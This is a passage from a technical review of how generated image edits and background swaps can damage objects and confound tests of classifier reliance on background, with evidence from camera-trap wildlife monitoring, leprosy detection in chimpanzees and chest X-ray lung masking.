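Generators can extend the object beyond its outline or redraw it. Diffusion editors that work without a mask slightly change every pixel (*DEAL-300K*, 2025). A generated background can also hide an intact object. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) found that textured backgrounds sometimes camouflaged the object, and it used slightly wider masks to keep the object's boundary clear.

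Methods that recombine object and scene inside CLIP produce no image to inspect. A vector meant to represent only the bird may also encode information about the lake or omit information about the bird.

### Controls that separate the causes

An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model classifies the same objects in four versions. The repaired background is the original scene with the object removed and the hole filled by an inpainting program.

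| Version | Accuracy | Drop | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 90% | | |
| Object on its own repaired background | 86% | 4 points | Editing damage |
| Object on other backgrounds of its class | 78% | 8 points | Loss of the particular setting |
| Object on random backgrounds | 70% | 8 points | Loss of class information in the scene |

Accuracy falls 20 points from the first row to the last, but the second row shows that cutting and pasting caused 4 points of that drop, so not all of it is due to the background. A 4-point drop is measurable with 1,000 objects. If 70 objects go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the standard error is about one point.

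Pasting an object back onto its original background can hide some damage, though. If the mask misses a bird's legs, they stay in the background, and pasting the bird back makes it whole again. On any other background the legs are missing, and the experimenter would mistake this damage for an effect of the setting. A rim of old scenery around the object also blends into the original background but stands out on others, and the object's lighting always matches the original. A stricter control fills in a wider area than the cut-out, which removes the missed parts from the background too.

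Familiar context can also compensate for damage to the object. A model might recognise a legless duck on its original pond but not on a road, so the 4 points are best read as a minimum.

Few studies include all four versions. *Noise or Signal* used same-class and random backgrounds but didn't paste objects back into their original images, so the drop in accuracy on same-class backgrounds could come from damage to the object or from the loss of its original background.

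*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) compares objects on their own backgrounds with objects on random ones. The objects are cut from ImageNet pictures and pasted at three sizes onto repaired scenes. Nauen and colleagues ran this test on a small vision transformer that scored 79.1% on the ordinary photographs. These are the model's results with the object in the centre.

| Object size | Own background | Random background | Drop |
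|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 40.5% | 10.3% | 30.2 points |
| 84 pixels | 56.8% | 31.3% | 25.5 points |
| 112 pixels | 70.9% | 55.2% | 15.7 points |

Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels on its own background lowered accuracy by 30.4 points, about twice as much as swapping the background at the larger size. A composite at the wrong scale could therefore cause a large drop that has little to do with the background. The random backgrounds may also add cues to other classes as well as remove context, because *Corner Cases* reports that scenes repaired after an object is removed still contain cues to that object's class.

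*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) uses similar controls to test programs that detect faked backgrounds. Its dataset has 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs. One control pastes the subject onto a resampled copy of its own picture. Another passes the picture through a diffusion model's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs it, and then restores the subject. People can't distinguish these controls from the originals, but a detector of AI-generated images flagged most of the reconstructed ones. An audit that uses generated backgrounds therefore needs a control image that goes through the generator but keeps its original scene.

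### Generators that extend the object

Inpainting models learn to fill gaps in pictures, so they often continue an object into the blank area around it. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues, 2024) calls this object expansion. In its examples, the models give tables longer legs and turn a bench into a bed.

To measure it, they use a segmentation model to outline the object before and after the edit, guided by the same points in both pictures. Expansion is the area the object gains, as a share of the whole picture:

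E = area(m_after ∪ m_before) − area(m_before)

m_before and m_after are the object's outlines before and after the edit. With Stable Inpainting 2.0, a widely used model, the object expanded by an average of 6% to 12% of the picture on five test sets. If an object fills 30% of the picture, an expansion of 12% of the picture makes it 40% larger. Adding a network that receives the object's outline as an extra input reduced expansion to between 1% and 4%.

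These averages don't show how often the edit failed, since a few objects may have grown a lot and the rest hardly at all. The formula also counts segmentation errors outside the first outline as growth and ignores any part of the object that disappeared.

Stable Inpainting expanded objects about as much in likely settings (10.4% of the picture) as in unlikely ones (10.2%). Expansion was greatest for food, kitchenware and furniture and least for animals and sports equipment, so bird pictures may be affected less than pictures of household objects.

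Pasting the original pixels back doesn't solve this, because the new table legs lie outside the original outline. Uluirmak and Kurban discarded any picture whose restored subject had a root mean square difference from the original of more than about 4.5 grey levels out of 255. This filter and two others together removed 0.4% of the pictures. But the subject filter doesn't compare pixels outside the outline or in a three-pixel margin inside it, so the low removal rate doesn't rule out expansion.

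### Damage that looks like a background effect

Malik and colleagues tested whether an earlier editing method, LANCE, changes the object as well as the scene. LANCE rewords a picture's caption and uses a diffusion model to alter the picture to match. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, its edits lowered the average accuracy of seven classifiers from 97.7% to 85.4%. When Malik and colleagues masked the background, accuracy was 84.4% on the original pictures and 71.6% on the edited ones.

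The 12.8-point loss without any background is slightly larger than the 12.3-point loss on the full pictures, so damage to the object could explain the entire apparent background effect. However, it is unclear which masks were used for the edited pictures. If they were the original masks, they would cut off parts of any object that had moved but was not damaged.

Malik and colleagues designed their method to preserve the object by giving an inpainting model the object's mask. From 30,000 pictures that an ensemble of classifiers recognised well, they removed those with unclear boundaries between object and background, which left 15,000. They then kept only the 5,505 with accurate masks. This last step removed about 63% of the 15,000, although some of the rejected masks may still have been usable, because the standard was high.

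They also segmented the edited pictures and measured how much the new masks overlap with the originals, as the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The accuracy figures below are averages over seven ImageNet classifiers and seven versions of CLIP.

| Background | Overlap of at least 0.8 | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | CLIP, object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 98.3% | 79.1% | 20.1% |
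| From the class name | 64.9% | 95.8% | 82.9% | 34.6% |
| From a caption | 69.6% | 92.1% | 72.2% | 24.6% |
| Altered colour | 89.7% | 85.2% | 61.2% | 6.3% |
| Altered texture | 91.0% | 80.2% | 59.8% | 6.0% |

Colours and textures lowered accuracy most but changed the object's outline least. Expansion and camouflage probably explain little of those drops, because the segmentation model could usually still find the object in its original shape.

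By contrast, CLIP's accuracy rose when backgrounds were generated from the class name, although more than a third of the masks no longer matched well. Malik and colleagues attribute poor matches to the segmentation model, but the generator may also have extended the object or added another of the same kind. CLIP identified the class from these backgrounds alone 34.6% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the original backgrounds. Higher accuracy after an edit is therefore no evidence that the object survived, since the new background may itself indicate the class.

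### Realistic edits that change the subject

An edit can look realistic and keep the subject's outline but change the details that identify it. Posada, Karbole and colleagues measured this in cross-sectional scans of the retina in *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026). They altered signs of an eye disease rather than backgrounds, but their checks apply to any generated edit.

They trained a network to classify whether two scans show the same eye, with a threshold that accepts at most 0.1% of pairs from different eyes. They counted an edited scan only if the network recognised the same eye in an unedited later scan. This keeps ordinary changes between visits, and many of the network's mistakes, from counting as editing damage.

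Four clinically trained readers also each judged whether 240 pairs of scans showed the same eye. Each of three editing methods supplied 60 pairs, and the other 60 were genuine scans. Half of each set showed the same eye. One method, SDEdit, adds noise to the scan and then regenerates it. When the researchers chose its settings only for realism and successful editing, readers judged its edits to show a different eye more often than the same eye. Readers did about as well on pairs from the other two methods as on genuine pairs.

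Weaker editing preserved the eye's identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. Posada and colleagues also argue against measuring identity by how much the picture changes overall. A tiny change to the blood vessels can make the picture show a different eye, while a large change elsewhere may not.

People who check edits of ordinary photographs also find frequent damage. In *EditInspector* (2025), three crowd workers assessed each edit. By majority vote, 85% of the edits reflected the instruction, but 38% had significant visual flaws. *DEAL-300K* discarded 401 of 4,000 test edits, or 10%, as clearly poor. These rates cover flaws anywhere in the picture, so they don't directly measure damage to one object.

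The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests AI systems that grade edited pictures. It adds cues to the pictures that should leave the edit itself unchanged. Annotators reported whether each cue had changed the edit, and they saw sham-treated pictures as a control. For one cue, a small inset, they answered "yes" in 2 of 30 cases and "yes" or "slightly" in 11 of 30. The sham pictures had no failures by either standard. A second annotator agreed on 98.3% of 60 items, but both annotators knew the hypothesis. With 30 pictures, even zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

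Crowd workers may also miss damage to the details that distinguish similar species. An annotator who can't distinguish two sparrow species can't tell whether an edit has turned one into the other. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cites a finding that, for fine-grained categories, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

### What construction pipelines have to filter

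Researchers who build edited pictures in bulk need automatic rules for rejecting bad ones. In *ForAug*, a segmentation model proposes up to three masks per picture, using the class name and broader terms such as "horse" for "sorrel". A narrow mask may omit part of the object and leave it in the background, while a wide one includes the whole object and some scenery. The pipeline keeps the mask with the highest score:

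score = log p_obj + log(1 − p_bg) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

p_obj is the average probability that six classifiers assign to the correct class when given the object on grey, p_bg is the same average for the repaired background, and s is the object's size divided by the background's.

Suppose a narrow mask has p_obj = 0.6, p_bg = 0.3 and s = 0.1, for a score of −0.87. A wider mask with p_obj = 0.9, p_bg = 0.05 and s = 0.3 has a higher score, −0.60. If the wider mask were larger, with s = 0.5, its score would fall to −1.18, and the narrow mask would have the higher score.

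The rule is weak when the classifiers rely on scenery. If they associate grass with cows, including grass in the cow's mask can raise p_obj and lower p_bg. Both changes improve the score, and only the size term penalizes the added grass.

Nauen and colleagues checked their masks against human-drawn boxes. On average, 91.0% of a mask's area lay inside the box, but a mask covering only a cow's head would score 100%. They also measured the overlap between the human-drawn boxes and boxes drawn around the masks, which is more sensitive to missing parts, and found it was 76.1%. They also dropped the 10% of backgrounds in which inpainting had filled at least 80% of the picture.

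Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, decided against extracting the object at inference because extraction would have to be reliable for every new picture and would add computation each time. They instead swap backgrounds during training, using a small network trained to find the foreground from a few hundred labelled pictures (287 for Waterbirds). Even when every training bird had its usual background, their classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training.

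Scrambled pixels also worked well in place of a realistic fill. A classifier can adapt to crude edits during training, and a few bad masks among thousands do little harm. Once the model is fixed, it can no longer adapt, and a single bad mask can change its prediction for that image.

Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* is a dataset of about 60,000 images that show the same people in different religious, national or economic settings. An image editor inserts each generated person into a real scene. A filter then uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to compare the result with both sources, and rejects images with a similarity below 0.75 to the scene or 0.85 to the person. A program then removes the person, and a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, must recognise the setting from what remains.

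The pipeline regenerates failed edits up to 25 times with the same scene, then tries new scenes. Thoughtworks reports that it preserved over 98% of the data, but most first attempts may have failed. If 15% of attempts passed, 25 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Repeated attempts also favour images that happen to score well on the filter, including any with damage CLIP doesn't detect. People reviewed random samples of 100 images, which is a more direct check.

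### Why CLIP is a weak check on edits meant to correct CLIP

CLIP similarity between whole pictures depends on the scene as well as the object. Suppose, as a simplification, that a photo shows a bird on a lake, and that the bird accounts for 40% of the squared length of the photo's CLIP vector and the lake for 60%, with no interaction between them. An edit that keeps the bird and replaces the lake with an unrelated scene has a similarity of 0.4 to the original. An edit that keeps the lake and replaces the bird with an unrelated object scores 0.6, so a filter based on this similarity would prefer the edit that lost the bird.

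Measures other than CLIP have the same problem. *LUSD* (2025) found that a method that leaves the picture unchanged ranks first on three common measures of preservation, which are based on pixels, CLIP and DINO (a family of vision models trained without captions). *h-Edit* (2025) warns that the DINO distance between whole pictures penalises a background change even when everything else is intact. *GIE-Bench* (2025) addresses this by comparing only the areas that an edit should leave alone, which for a background swap means the object. Its scores correlate strongly with human ratings.

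Computing CLIP similarity on the object alone excludes the scene, but the score is still subject to CLIP's weaknesses. In Wu and Cai's test, CLIP classified nearly half of the waterbirds as land birds even with blank backgrounds. If CLIP gives little weight to the features that separate the two classes, an edit could erase those features and barely change the similarity score.

A CLIP-based filter can also distort an audit. Suppose CLIP correctly classifies 700 of 1,000 undamaged composites. If the filter rejects half of the composites CLIP gets wrong and a tenth of those it gets right, 780 remain, and CLIP classifies 630 of them correctly. Its apparent accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, even though neither the model nor the objects changed.

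*ObjectCompose* has a milder form of this circularity. Malik and colleagues checked for unwanted objects in their coloured backgrounds with EVA-CLIP, a model closely related to CLIP. Naming the background in the prompts raised accuracy from 88.3% to 93.0%, and they concluded that unwanted objects had not caused the original drop. But a CLIP text encoder had also guided the generator, so the check and the generator may share errors. They also inspected the remaining mistakes manually, which is better evidence.

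CLIP can still be adequate for comparing generators. In *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026), a study of models that place a given subject in new videos, CLIP ranked the generators much as two other embedding models did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 1.00. These rankings compare average performance, so they don't show whether CLIP can identify the individual edits that damaged a bird.

Segmentation overlap detects whether the object has grown or lost parts, but it misses changes inside the outline, such as a redrawn beak. Human labels directly test whether the object is still recognisable, but they are expensive, and people can infer the object from its scene. Annotators should therefore see the object on a plain background, and they should not know which version is the edit.

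Comparing features from another model takes less work, but those features also encode the background. In *ObjectCompose*, classifiers built on DINOv2 recognised 39.0% of pictures with the object hidden, almost twice CLIP's share. *Inference Dynamics* partly avoids this problem by masking the background before comparing DINOv2 features. It also checks the pixels outside the edited area, except for a five-pixel band around the object, and adds visual inspection.

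Outlines and human labels cannot be used to check vectors recombined inside CLIP. One possible test is to place the same bird in several scenes and extract its object vector from each. If a simple classifier can predict from those vectors whether the bird stood on land or water, they still contain information about the background. If it can no longer identify the bird's species, the extraction has removed part of the object.

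## Evidence from wildlife monitoring and medical imaging

Most of the tests described so far used composites or pictures chosen to separate the object from its scene. In wildlife monitoring and chest radiology, any link between background and label comes from where and how people take the pictures. Researchers in both fields often remove the background before classification, but they usually train the classifier on pictures cropped or masked in the same way. Their results show how useful the background is, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of changing the background for a model trained on whole pictures.

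### Why fixed cameras invite shortcuts

A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when it detects motion or heat. It photographs the same bushes and rocks thousands of times, and each site has its own mix of species. If nine in ten animals at one site are opossums, a network can reach 90% accuracy there by recognising the bushes and labelling every image "opossum". This shortcut fails at other sites.

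In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect using 57,868 photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained networks on photographs from ten sites, then tested them on photographs taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites. One network received whole photographs, and another received crops based on boxes that people had drawn around the animals.

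| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Crop | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites, but even with crops, the error was more than twice as high at new sites. Some background remains inside a crop, and a new site can also change the lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

### Finding the animal, then naming it

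In practice, a detector has to draw the bounding boxes, usually MegaDetector, which finds animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. A second network then classifies the crop. Google's *SpeciesNet* combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has more than 2,000 labels. By default it crops the photograph to the detector's top-scoring box, but another version from Google classifies the whole photograph.

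Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, compared the two approaches on a very large collection that included many rare species. Cropping improved macro-averaged F1, which combines missed and false identifications for each species and gives every species equal weight, by around 25%. They found a similar benefit on two public datasets, one large and one smaller.

*A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) also found crops significantly better and attributed this to less background. That is one possible reason, but cropping enlarges the animal too. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 480 reduces a 200-pixel-wide animal to 48 pixels, whereas in a tight crop the animal can fill the frame.

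Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, help separate the two effects. They trained networks on whole photographs, on crops, and on crops from which a segmentation model had removed the remaining background. The table shows the networks' accuracy on photographs from the collection Beery and colleagues used.

| Network and site | Whole photograph | Crop | Masked crop |
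|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT, familiar | 84.4% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| BEiT, new | 54.4% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| BEiTV2, familiar | 85.9% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| BEiTV2, new | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| EfficientViT, familiar | 83.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| EfficientViT, new | 60.4% | 76.9% | 74.2% |

Cropping reduced the average gap between familiar and new sites from 28.7 points to 13.3. When the rest of the background was also masked, the gap was 13.8, so scenery inside the crop probably explains little of what remained. However, poor masks could have hidden some benefit, because the segmentation model performed poorly on infrared pictures and small animals. The results for new sites also come from the only camera that Beery and colleagues set aside for validation at new sites.

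SpeciesNet can also use context from outside the picture. If the user supplies the country and the program's rules exclude the predicted species there, the program replaces the prediction with a broader label, such as the animal's family. Like the written habitat records that improved fungus identification, this information helps, and the network doesn't have to infer it from the scenery.

### When the detector makes a mistake

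A classifier that receives only crops can't identify an animal the detector misses. If the detector draws a box around a bush, a classifier without an "empty" label has to name an animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) tested this kind of pipeline on 20,212 British photographs. The pipeline reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty pictures, or 29.7%. A newer classifier with the same detector made this mistake on the same 848 pictures. SpeciesNet, which has a "blank" label, made it on only 7.4% of the empty pictures.

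Missed animals were much rarer. Fergus's pipeline gave an animal label to 99.4% of the pictures that contained an animal. In most of the remaining 0.6%, no detection passed the confidence threshold, even though some of the animals were clearly visible.

The whole photograph can serve as a fallback when the detector finds nothing. Vyskočil and Picek compared labelling such photographs as empty with sending them to a second classifier trained on whole photographs. Accuracy was about 50% with the first method and 67 to 68% with the second.

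*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports a test of animal identification on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. MegaDetector followed by a classifier trained on African species identified 90.1% correctly, although neither was trained on these photographs. Two models trained on the same regional data to find and name animals in one step scored 54.7% and 55.6%, and failed to find an animal in about a quarter of the photographs. This comparison favours separate detection, but the systems also differ in design, and MegaDetector had been trained on millions of pictures from many other projects.

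SpeciesNet scored 53.0% on the same photographs, mainly because it often gave a broader label instead of a species. It named a species in only 57% of them, which implies that about 93% of those names were correct.

### What the empty scene reveals about behaviour

Fixed cameras also record their scenes with no animal present, which gives researchers a real background-only input without the animal-shaped hole that masking leaves. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) paired 5,070 short videos of chimpanzees with videos of the same places without them, from 389 camera sites in six African countries. They trained networks to recognise behaviours such as climbing and feeding.

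The table shows mean average precision, in percent, for a three-dimensional version of ResNet-50 that analyses several frames together. All networks were tested on videos with chimpanzees.

| Training input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No visual information | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Empty scenes | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Chimpanzee videos | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| Features from both, combined | 53.6 | 39.2 |

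The network trained on empty scenes scored about two thirds as high as the one trained on chimpanzee videos. Some of the information was specific to the training sites, but some carried over to new sites, since trees suggest climbing and paths suggest travel. Combining both sources raised the score at new sites by 8.3 points, so context can help even when the particular background is unfamiliar.

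Brookes and colleagues also tried subtracting background features from the chimpanzee features during training, reducing the amount subtracted to zero by the end. This raised the score at new sites from 30.9 to 36.3. Both methods helped, which suggests the scene contains useful evidence that an ordinary network doesn't learn to use well.

### Seals in 15 new scenes

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the image backgrounds while keeping the model fixed. Their model detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. From 76 test pictures, they selected the 44 in which it detected seals with at least 0.40 confidence. They cut out the detected seals and pasted them into 15 generated scenes, which made 660 composites. The model detected nothing in 42 of these (6.4%).

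| Scene | Composites with no detection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 14 of 44 | 31.8% |
| Rocky ground | 8 of 44 | 18.2% |
| Winter | 7 of 44 | 15.9% |
| The other 12 scenes together | 13 of 528 | 2.5% |

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that sand, rock or snow sometimes obscured the seals' features. The seals lay on top of the new backgrounds, so they probably mean the seals' outlines stood out less. Sand alone can't explain the losses, because desert scenes caused almost none.

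The experiment shows that the detector can usually find these seals without their original ice or water, but context could still affect detection. All 44 originals had confident detections, so the test excluded seals that the detector missed or found only with difficulty. The masks also extended three pixels beyond each seal, which kept a thin rim of the original surroundings. The experiment had no control that pasted the seals back onto their own backgrounds, so editing damage could account for some of the losses.

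The 6.4% figure may also understate the failures, because it counts a picture as a loss only if the detector finds nothing in it. A picture isn't counted if the detector misses one of two seals, or misses the only seal but mistakes a cloud for one. Cloudy and studio scenes did produce false detections of this kind.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also removed the seals and filled the gaps with plausible ice or water. The detector then found nothing in 36 of the 44 pictures, which is further evidence that it relied mainly on the animals. When they tried to replace seals with boats, the generator produced 20 plausible boats, and the detector labelled half of them as seals. In a seal survey, mistaking other objects for seals may therefore be a bigger problem than unusual backgrounds.

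They recommend using such edits during validation or to investigate failures, because generating them routinely would take too much computing time. Computing time would also limit a flip-rate check that generates new scenes for every picture.

### Signs of leprosy in wild chimpanzees

In medical tasks, removing the background can also remove signs of disease. In *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees*, Murray, Bowland and colleagues (2026) looked for severe leprosy in camera-trap videos from Guinea-Bissau. Its visible signs include pale patches, nodules, thickened ears and deformed hands. The test videos included footage from cameras and of chimpanzees that were absent from training.

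The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy examples. With whole frames, the best network reached 75.7% at a width of 224 pixels and 76.6% at 896 pixels. Crops gave 82.8 to 86.6% when evaluated on the same frames, so resolution alone did not explain the benefit of cropping. Crops also removed other chimpanzees from view.

Murray and colleagues then replaced the background inside the crops with grey. The table compares results for individual crops.

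| Network | Balanced accuracy, crop | Balanced accuracy, masked | Diseased examples found, crop | Diseased examples found, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 58.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 83.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 81.7% | 65.7% | 64.0% |

One possible explanation is that inaccurate masks removed some of the affected skin. Ears and hands lie at the edge of the body, where a small mask error can remove an important sign. The other possible explanation is that the background contained cues to the disease, but Murray and colleagues consider this unlikely.

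Masking also made ResNet-18 less likely to apply the leprosy label. The share of its leprosy labels that were correct rose from 62.2% to 81.6%, so a lower decision threshold might have recovered some of the missed cases. The test set had only 17 tracks of diseased chimpanzees (a track follows one animal through a video), so small differences between networks mean little.

### Masking the lungs

A chest X-ray shows bones, the heart and any medical devices as well as the lungs. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026), heat maps indicated that networks trained to recognise COVID-19 used areas outside the lungs. The paper concludes that lung segmentation is necessary for a reliable diagnosis. But heat maps only suggest which areas a network uses, and don't show whether masking the areas outside the lungs improves its diagnoses.

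In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 10,486 X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection. They trained networks to recognise masses, nodules, pneumonia, fluid in the lungs and scarring. They used a segmentation model to outline the lungs, then expanded the outlines slightly for a tight mask and much further for a loose one.

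The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing would give 50%. The "no finding" AUROC measures how well a network identifies X-rays with none of the abnormalities.

| Network and task | Original | Tight mask | Loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, five abnormalities | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
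| DenseNet121, five abnormalities | 78.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| ResNet50, no finding | 77.2% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| DenseNet121, no finding | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.3% |

Tight masks slightly reduced performance on the abnormalities, and loose masks recovered most of the loss. Pneumonia scores fell most under tight masks, by 1.7 points for ResNet50 and 2.4 for DenseNet121. Miao and colleagues suggest that tight masks removed useful anatomy around the lungs, including the area where the airways and blood vessels enter. Loose masks significantly improved ResNet50's "no finding" score, but not DenseNet121's.

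These results don't show how masking would affect accuracy at a new hospital, because the training and test images came from the same collection. A shortcut outside the lungs would have worked in both, which gives the unmasked images an advantage. Suppose a network using unmasked X-rays is 85% accurate at its original hospital and 70% accurate at a new one, while a network using masked X-rays is 80% accurate at both. A test at the original hospital would put the unmasked network five points ahead, even though the masked network is ten points better at the new hospital.

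Miao and colleagues also divided the data by image instead of by patient. X-rays of the same person could therefore appear in both training and test sets, which may have made all the scores too high.

A lung mask can also leave a shortcut in place, as with the support tubes in the Test-Time Reasoning experiments. An X-ray projects the chest onto a flat image, so even a wire lying on the skin can appear inside the outline of the lungs. Removing such a device would require filling in the tissue behind it, which could hide real signs of disease or add false ones.

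In skin images, a mask can exclude a shortcut such as a coloured patch beside the lesion, but it has to follow the lesion's edge closely. An irregular border is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a mask that smooths or trims the edge may remove diagnostic evidence.

### Systems in use and the cost of errors

Wildlife agencies already use pipelines that detect animals before identifying their species. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an early case involving 4.8 million images from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game. The project owner estimated that filtering out images without confident detections spared staff from reviewing about 80% of the total. The department now uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, and people verify the results (Birch and Morris, 2026, *Where wild things roam*). Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use Fergus's alert system for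 purposes that include preventing conflict between people and elephants.

The accuracy figures for these tools come from stored, labelled photographs. According to Birch and Morris, SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the animal images in camera-trap projects held out from training. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. The chest X-ray and leprosy results also come from stored data. The leprosy system still needs an automatic detector and tracker, because its tests used boxes that people had checked.

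The background is easier to define in wildlife pictures than in medical ones. For species identification, the background is everything except the animal, though the scene can be evidence of behaviour. On a chest X-ray, the heart and the tissue around the lungs may help with a diagnosis, so the outline of the lungs doesn't neatly separate evidence from background.

Miao and colleagues also warn that lung masks may be less accurate when disease obscures the edge of the lungs, which can be when accurate masks matter most. The masks from their segmentation model overlapped almost perfectly with the reference masks on 44 test images, but those images came from the hospital that supplied the model's training data. They checked the masks on the X-rays used for diagnosis only by eye.

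Some errors also matter more than others. Google designed SpeciesNet on the principle that missing an animal can be worse than misidentifying it, and an alert system can't warn rangers about an animal it doesn't detect. Many wildlife studies instead combine labels into measures such as species richness and activity patterns, which *Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images* examines. Random errors may partly cancel out in such measures, but a background shortcut can cause the same error repeatedly at one site.

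Camera traps also often take several pictures of the same animal, so a classifier has more than one chance to classify it correctly. Averaging the leprosy predictions over each track identified 15 of the 17 diseased tracks with no false alarms among 239 healthy ones. A diagnosis from a single X-ray has no other predictions to average, and a missed disease could delay a patient's treatment.
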